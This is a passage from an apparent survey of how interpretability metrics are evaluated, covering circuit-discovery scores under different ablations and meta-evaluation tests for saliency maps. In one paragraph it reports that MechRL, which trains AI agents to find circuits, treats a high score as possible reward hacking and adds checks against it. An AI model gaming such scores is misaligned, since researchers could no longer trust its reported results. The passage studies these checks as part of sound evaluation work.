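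A controlled experiment used candidates made by swapping anywhere from one component to 75% of the components in the known or published circuit, called the reference. No search was involved, so any misranking had to come from the evaluation. The results on InterpBench depended heavily on the ablation. Under resampling, the score misranked 50 of 1,769 pairs of a built-in circuit and an edited one, and the circuit it favored was never five or more points worse at matching the model. Under zero ablation, it misranked 539 pairs, and in 364 of these the favored circuit was at least five points worse. The built-in circuits match their models at least 97% of the time, so the edited circuit must have been the worse one in all 364. On one task, the average shortfall was 61 points.

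Geng and colleagues then ran four automated search methods 30 times per task. ACDC deletes connections one at a time, EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's effect from gradients, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The table compares circuits found by the same method for the same task.

| Suite and ablation | Pairs misranked | Median shortfall, in points | Shortfalls of 5 points or more |
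|---|---|---|---|
| Human, resampling | 18.0% | 0.67 | 36 of 959 |
| Human, mean | 27.6% | 1.00 | 136 of 1,467 |
| Human, zero | 41.2% | 1.67 | 506 of 2,192 |
| InterpBench, resampling | 8.7% | 0.11 | 2 of 1,310 |
| InterpBench, mean | 12.0% | 0.33 | 24 of 1,813 |
| InterpBench, zero | 28.9% | 0.37 | 299 of 4,362 |

Changing the formula doesn't help much. On the Human suite under resampling, logit difference misranked 16.4% of pairs and probability difference 17.6%.

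The misranking rates seem worse than the shortfalls. Each circuit was tested on 100 prompts, with three replacement prompts for each, so on most of the Human tasks a shortfall of 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. Many of these pairs are close to ties, and a different set of test prompts might reverse some of them. The large shortfalls are harder to attribute to the choice of prompts, and most of them occur under zero ablation.

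Some of the references are also worse standards than others. The published circuit for completing Python documentation matched its model on only 34% of held-out prompts, and three of the four search methods found circuits that did better on average.

### Why a better search doesn't help

A search selects the circuit with the highest score, so any fault in the score affects which circuit it selects. Geng and colleagues call this an objective-level recovery gap and attribute it to "context distortion", meaning that ablation changes the inputs to the components that stay on. A circuit can then score highest because it performs well with the replacement values.

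Take a made-up model that answers "Mary" when its output is positive and "John" when it is negative:

output = gate × strong clue + weak clue

The strong clue is +4 or −4, the weak clue is +1 or −1, and their signs agree on 80% of prompts. The gate is 1 on every prompt, so the model always follows the strong clue. If a circuit may keep only one of the three inputs, it agrees with the model this often:

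| Input kept | Zero ablation | Resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Strong clue | 50% | 100% |
| Weak clue | 80% | 50% |

Zero ablation closes the gate and blocks the strong clue, which reduces the circuit to chance accuracy. A search that uses zero ablation will therefore select the weak clue, and a more thorough search will only select it more reliably. Resampling instead takes the gate's value from another prompt, where it is also 1, so the gate stays open.

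To test their explanation, Geng and colleagues took 100 misranked pairs from the search results, in which the better circuit scored at least half a point worse. They put some of the intact model's signals back on the connections outside the circuits, trying up to 50 combinations per pair. In 96 pairs, at least one combination gave the better circuit the better score on both sets of prompts. This supports the explanation, but they didn't check how often other changes of the same size would have reversed the ranking. Some of the scores may have been so close that almost any change would have reversed it.

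In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained models in which most weights are zero and pruned them down to small circuits. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026) repeated this with small models and prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right answer is "him". The two names in the pruning prompts always had opposite genders, so a circuit could predict the right pronoun either from Leo's name or by predicting the opposite of Mia's gender.

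On prompts where both names had the same gender, the original model was right 81% of the time, so it mostly wasn't using the shortcut. Drori pruned it 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that did well on the pruning prompts. Many were wrong on nearly every same-gender prompt. Pruning also found a circuit of about 30 nodes that answered "when" after female names and "is" after male ones, with over 95% accuracy. The model had never learned this nonsense task, so pruning had no mechanism to recover. Somewhat reassuringly, the circuit for the real pronoun task was smaller, at about 10 nodes.

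Drori also says he switched to zero ablation early on because it usually gave smaller circuits for the same performance. He later wrote that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for a simple pronoun task. If he is right, he gamed a circuit score without meaning to.

### Different ablations ask different questions

One reply is that the right circuit depends on the choice of ablation. Miller and colleagues make this argument with Tracr models, tiny transformers that researchers compile from a written program instead of training. One such model computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit has to include the connection, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the circuit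 can leave the connection out.

Earlier researchers tested three search methods on such models and found that none fully recovered the circuit that zero ablation requires, which they treated as the correct one. But the methods used resampling or approximated it. When Miller and colleagues compared the results with the circuit that resampling requires, and had all three methods select connections, each recovered it perfectly.

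For IOI, they recommend zero ablation to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation to study only the choice between names. The same choice of scope applies to the gate in the made-up model. If opening the gate is part of the task, a circuit that doesn't open it is incomplete and should score low.

This reply explains much of what Geng and colleagues found under zero and mean ablation. They always measured held-out behaviour under resampling, so those circuits were judged with a different ablation from the one used to select them. The reply can't explain the 18% under resampling, where both measurements use the same ablation.

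Part of that 18% may arise because KL compares probabilities, while held-out agreement compares answers. Suppose the model gives Mary 51% and John 49%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% has a KL of only 0.0008 but the wrong answer. A circuit that gives them 80% and 20% has the right answer but a KL of 0.21. The two metrics rank these circuits in opposite orders, and it isn't obvious that KL's ranking is the wrong one.

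The reply also doesn't work for Drori's shortcut circuits. With nothing ablated, the original model got most of the same-gender prompts right, and a circuit that gets them wrong doesn't explain this under any definition. People who say that a circuit is how GPT-2 does a task usually mean the model as it normally runs. Ablation is a way to test that claim, and the ablation chosen can be a bad test.

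### Does the circuit make the same mistakes?

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, by an overlapping team (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), tested whether circuits reproduce the model's errors. Under mean ablation, the published IOI circuit has a normalised score of 0.956. It agrees with GPT-2 on 99.5% of the prompts GPT-2 gets right, but on only 15.2% of those GPT-2 gets wrong. With resampling instead, the score falls to 0.644, but the circuit reproduces 40.6% of the errors.

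GPT-2 makes only 884 errors in 100,000 prompts, so they hardly affect an average. A rule that always gives the correct name would agree with GPT-2 on 99.1% of these prompts without containing any information about how GPT-2 works. In the misranking study, the published circuit agreed with GPT-2 on 99.0% of held-out prompts, so on IOI that measure probably couldn't have distinguished the circuit from such a rule.

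The circuit can include causes of the model's errors, although one could reasonably argue that it was only meant to explain how the model succeeds. Zhang and colleagues added attention heads at 63 specific positions, chosen to reproduce the model's errors, and tested the expanded circuit on new prompts. It reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

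Researchers have not agreed on a replacement for the present scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common evaluation framework but still lists evaluation as an open problem. *MechRL* (2026), which trains AI agents to find circuits, treats a high score as possible reward hacking and adds three checks: ablating the circuit should destroy the behaviour, a random circuit of the same size should fail, and the circuit should contain the components that human researchers had identified. These checks would catch many bad circuits, but the last depends on the quality of the published circuit. Adding the heads that recover GPT-2's errors would earn no credit under that check, and *MechRL* would penalise the circuit for being larger.

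## Testing the metrics themselves

Geng and colleagues could count how often a circuit score picks the worse circuit because some of their test models had a built-in mechanism to compare with. Researchers testing metrics for attribution maps seldom have a known correct answer like this, so many tests check only whether a metric gives consistent results (reliability), not whether it measures what it should (validity). A metric can be reliable without being valid, just as a bathroom scale that shows 70 kg for everyone is consistent but doesn't measure weight.

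### Agreement from image to image

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a method that psychologists use to check whether examiners mark alike. They treated each image as an examiner who ranks the attribution methods by their scores on that image. They measured the agreement between these rankings with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

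An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings look random. Suppose a metric ranks method A above method B on 80% of images. Two images picked at random then give different rankings 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so alpha is 1 − 0.32 ÷ 0.5 = 0.36. Researchers often call anything below 0.65 unreliable. For alpha to reach 0.65, the metric would have to rank A above B on about 90% of images.

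The experiment used a small CIFAR-10 network, 10,000 test photographs and four attribution methods: the absolute gradient, gradient times input, SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the output score back through the layers. One metric overwrote 100 of the 1,024 pixels in order of importance and averaged the fall in confidence. Another overwrote single pixels and correlated each pixel's importance with the change in confidence. The alphas were:

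| Metric | Filled with average colour | Filled with random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Most important pixels first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least important pixels first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single pixels | 0.04 | 0.09 |

None comes close to 0.65. When the comparison also included an edge filter, the highest alpha rose to 0.48 because the filter consistently ranked low. A developer could therefore make a metric look more reliable by adding a very poor method to the comparison.

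A low alpha matters more when a doctor is looking at one scan than when a leaderboard averages scores over thousands of images. If method A wins on 80% of images, it will normally come first in every such average. A method may also really suit some images better than others.

But the averages were inconsistent too. When the most important pixels were removed first, gradient times input scored best with the average colour as filler, and SHAP scored best with random colours. When the least important pixels were removed first, the order reversed and the edge filter scored best, although it never uses the network. The filter gives flat areas such as a clear sky low importance, and painting those areas a single colour removes little information that the network uses. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network and present their results as an example of what can go wrong.

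The two removal orders also conflicted on individual SHAP maps. Their scores had a correlation of 0.77 across images, but a large fall in confidence is good in one order and bad in the other, so SHAP tended to do badly in one order on the images where it did well in the other. Perhaps some photographs are easier to disrupt regardless of which pixels are removed.

Agreement checks can expose a score that depends on a convenient filler or removal order, but not a bias that favours the same method on every image. A metric that measured only the smoothness of a map would probably rank the methods similarly each time and get a high alpha. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which adapts two of these tests, likewise treats reliability as necessary for validity but not proof of it. Tomsett and colleagues left ROAR out because it takes so much computation and gives one score per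 method. Alpha can't be calculated without a score for each image.

### Disturbing a metric on purpose

A good metric should ignore trivial changes and react to destructive ones. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, turned this into a test called MetaQuantus. They add noise to the images or to the network's weights, recompute the attribution maps and see what happens to the metric's scores. A disturbance counts as small if the network still predicts the same class, and as large if the prediction changes. Each metric gets four marks between 0 and 1:

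- after a small disturbance, the p-value of a statistical test for a change in the scores, where a high value means no sign of a change;
- after a small disturbance, how often the attribution methods keep their ranks;
- after a large disturbance, 1 minus the same p-value;
- after a large disturbance, how often the scores get worse.

The average of the four is the meta-consistency score. Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics, including these four on ImageNet:

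| Metric | What it measures | Meta-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping | How fast the output falls as the top-ranked pixels are replaced | 0.70 |
| Sparseness | How concentrated the map is | 0.64 |
| Pointing Game | Whether the top-ranked pixel lies on the object | 0.54 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | Whether random sets of pixels with more total importance affect the output more | 0.48 |

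The test is good at finding metrics that hardly react to anything. When Hedström and colleagues scrambled the network's weights, the Pointing Game's score got worse in only 2.6% of cases. They think this is because the marked objects are often so large that even a poor map can hit them.

They also tried a dummy metric that returns the same scores whatever the network or the map. Because its scores never change, it got full marks for ignoring small disturbances and zero for reacting to large ones. These marks average 0.50, slightly above the result for Faithfulness Correlation, though the difference is well within the margin of error. A meta-consistency score therefore means little unless compared with 0.50, much as a score for neuron descriptions means little unless compared with the score of the best rule that uses no explanation.

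One of the marks, which is based on a p-value, even favours the dummy. The p-value reaches 1 only when a metric's scores don't change at all, and it averages about 0.5 when they vary slightly by chance. A sensible metric can therefore lose half of this mark because of tiny random variations.

Sparseness did better than Faithfulness Correlation, although it is computed from the map alone, without querying the network. This isn't a flaw in Sparseness, which isn't meant to measure faithfulness, but it shows that a metric can do fairly well here without measuring it. A metric that rewards smooth maps might do well too, because slight noise would hardly change how smooth a map is, while heavy noise usually scatters the importance over the image. MetaQuantus could then give a good score to a metric with the bias that Song and colleagues found in ROAR, which was not among the ten metrics.

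A developer can also tune a metric to this test. Hedström and colleagues did so openly, as a suggested use of MetaQuantus. They tried Faithfulness Correlation with three fillers and four set sizes, and recommended the average colour with 102 pixels because it had the highest meta-consistency. The 12 settings had similar scores, so the choice made little difference. But this procedure finds the most consistent setting, which may not be the most accurate. The researchers warn that reliability doesn't imply validity and that people might misuse the test.

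Bora, Terhörst and colleagues (2026), in *FRIES*, have since proposed another framework for estimating how inconsistent such metrics are.

### Images with a known answer

Validity is easier to test when researchers know where the information is. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* introduced BlockMNIST, a dataset of images with two blocks, one at the top and one at the bottom. One block, which can be in either position, contains a handwritten digit, and the other contains an uninformative pattern. A good map should mark the block with the digit.

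The gradients of ordinary networks often marked both blocks. The researchers call this feature leakage, meaning that the gradient highlights places where the digit appears in other images. It is unrelated to masks that reveal the class.

A very small model shows how this happens. Each image has two blocks, each reduced to one number. The block with the signal is +1 or −1, the other is 0, and the label is the sign of the signal. The model f = x₁ + x₂ is always right, and its gradient is (1, 1) for every image, so the empty block gets as much importance as the block with the signal. The gradient is correct about the model, since changing the empty block would change the output, but it doesn't show which block determined the output for a particular image.

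The study's retraining test, DiffROAR, is a simple subtraction:

DiffROAR = accuracy with the top-ranked pixels − accuracy with the bottom-ranked pixels

In the small model, the gradient's two values are tied, so the "top" block is a random choice. It contains the signal half the time, and a retrained network guesses the rest of the time, so its accuracy is 75%. The "bottom" block also gives 75%, so DiffROAR is zero. A map that marks the signal gives 100% for the top block and 50% for the bottom, so its DiffROAR is 50 points.

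Taking the difference offers some protection against masks that reveal the class. If the outline of a map reveals the class, the top and bottom pixels may both do so, and part of the benefit cancels out. But DiffROAR would still rate a map highly if it encoded the class only in its top-ranked pixels, as L2X did with a single pixel.

BlockMNIST can also test a metric, by checking that it scores a map of the digit's block higher than a map of the other block. ROAR should pass easily, because its three main weaknesses can't show up in this data. The digit appears only once, so a retrained network can't find a second copy. The position of the hole is unrelated to which digit is missing. Both maps remove a block of the same size and shape, so neither gains from being smoother. A test with a known answer reveals only the faults that its data allow to occur, and a developer who knows the data can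 adjust a metric until it passes.

### Spoiling a good map step by step

*F-Fidelity* presents both a new metric and a way to test metrics on ordinary data. The metric works in three steps:

1. Train a copy of the model a little further on inputs with random parts missing, up to a share β of the whole input.
2. Take the s inputs that the map ranks highest and remove a random sample of them, never more than β of the whole input.
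3. Repeat with new samples and average the fall in accuracy. Then do the same for the lower-ranked inputs.

If α is the share of the top s that the evaluator wants to remove, the share actually removed is

min(α, β × number of inputs ÷ s)

Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, β is 10%, α is 50% and the map marks 400 pixels. Removing half of the marked pixels would take out 200, but β limits the removal to 100, so the share falls to 25%. The damaged image then has no more missing pixels than the copy was trained on. Their arrangement may still differ from the one in training, because they all fall in the marked area, while random masking spreads the same number over the whole image.

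The researchers made six versions of each map from SmoothGrad-Squared and Grad-CAM, replacing the map with noise in steps from 0% to 100%. Noisier versions should be less faithful, so the researchers checked whether each metric ranked them in that order. The table gives the rank correlations for removing the important pixels, with signs reversed from the paper so that 1 means the correct order and −1 means the exact reverse.

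| Images and maps | Plain removal | ROAR | Random partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps almost exactly backwards, generally placing noisier maps above cleaner ones. A plausible explanation is that the clean maps leave holes whose shape reveals the class, and noise blurs that shape. ROAR's preference for smooth maps can't explain the result, since noise makes a map less smooth. Plain removal, which involves no retraining, also misranked these maps. In that test, scattered holes may have disrupted the network more than compact ones, as they did in Muzellec and colleagues' experiment with random blobs.

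Removing only a random part of the marked pixels gave a perfect order without fine-tuning in three of the four cases. Fine-tuning was needed only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100. When the test kept the important pixels instead of removing them, all four metrics, including ROAR, produced the correct order every time. This supports Cai and colleagues' preference for keeping pixels.

On two text datasets, plain removal did about as well as F-Fidelity, and the paper sensibly recommends simpler metrics when a model handles missing words well. But the test maps go from clean to pure noise in large steps, so a metric that ranks them correctly may still fail to separate two good attribution methods.

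Adding noise also makes a map less smooth, not just less faithful. A metric that measured only smoothness, without using the network at all, would probably still rank the maps correctly, so this test would miss a bias toward smooth maps. It would be better to mix in the map of a different image, which would make the original less faithful but leave it about as smooth. The test also assumes that the original map is better than noise. If it were worse than random, adding noise would improve it, and a correct metric would fail the test.

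The same researchers created the new metric and the test, and they also had to choose α and β. There is no sign that they tuned these settings to the test, but anyone who proposes the next metric could tune its settings that way.

### Do high scores help people?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared scores with how well people judged a classifier. They showed 320 people photographs with the classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Most participants also saw a heatmap or three similar training photographs. The average accuracy, in percent, was:

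| Additional help | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three training photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

The heatmap that ignores the classifier comes from a separate network that finds the most eye-catching object, so it can't be a faithful explanation. On ImageNet, it helped people about as much as the real attribution maps did. On dog images, its users did significantly better than those who saw Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that keeps the classifier most confident. How much a heatmap helps people is therefore not a reliable measure of its faithfulness.

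The researchers then took 150 correctly classified photographs from each dataset and correlated people's accuracy with three automatic scores. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22. In every other case they were between −0.12 and 0.07, so the scores were almost no use for predicting which maps would help.

All three scores measure how well a map matches a box drawn around the object. None involves removing pixels, so the result is not direct evidence about ROAR or its successors. The correlations are also probably too low, because only about two people judged each photograph with a given kind of map, and with so few answers chance can hide a real relationship.

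Using only correctly classified photographs also meant that the right answer was always "yes". A map that makes people trust the classifier more raises their accuracy on such photographs, whether or not the map is faithful. In the full study, people who saw an explanation tended to accept the classifier's labels more often, except those who saw the heatmap that does not depend on the classifier. Someone could game such a test by drawing a neat outline around the object every time.

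Nguyen and colleagues reduced this risk in their main comparison by including wrong labels. A user study can also reveal explanations that score well but nobody can interpret, such as a single highlighted comma. Asking people which explanations they find helpful would be less informative. Schuff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated one decision aid as more helpful and trustworthy but performed better with the other.
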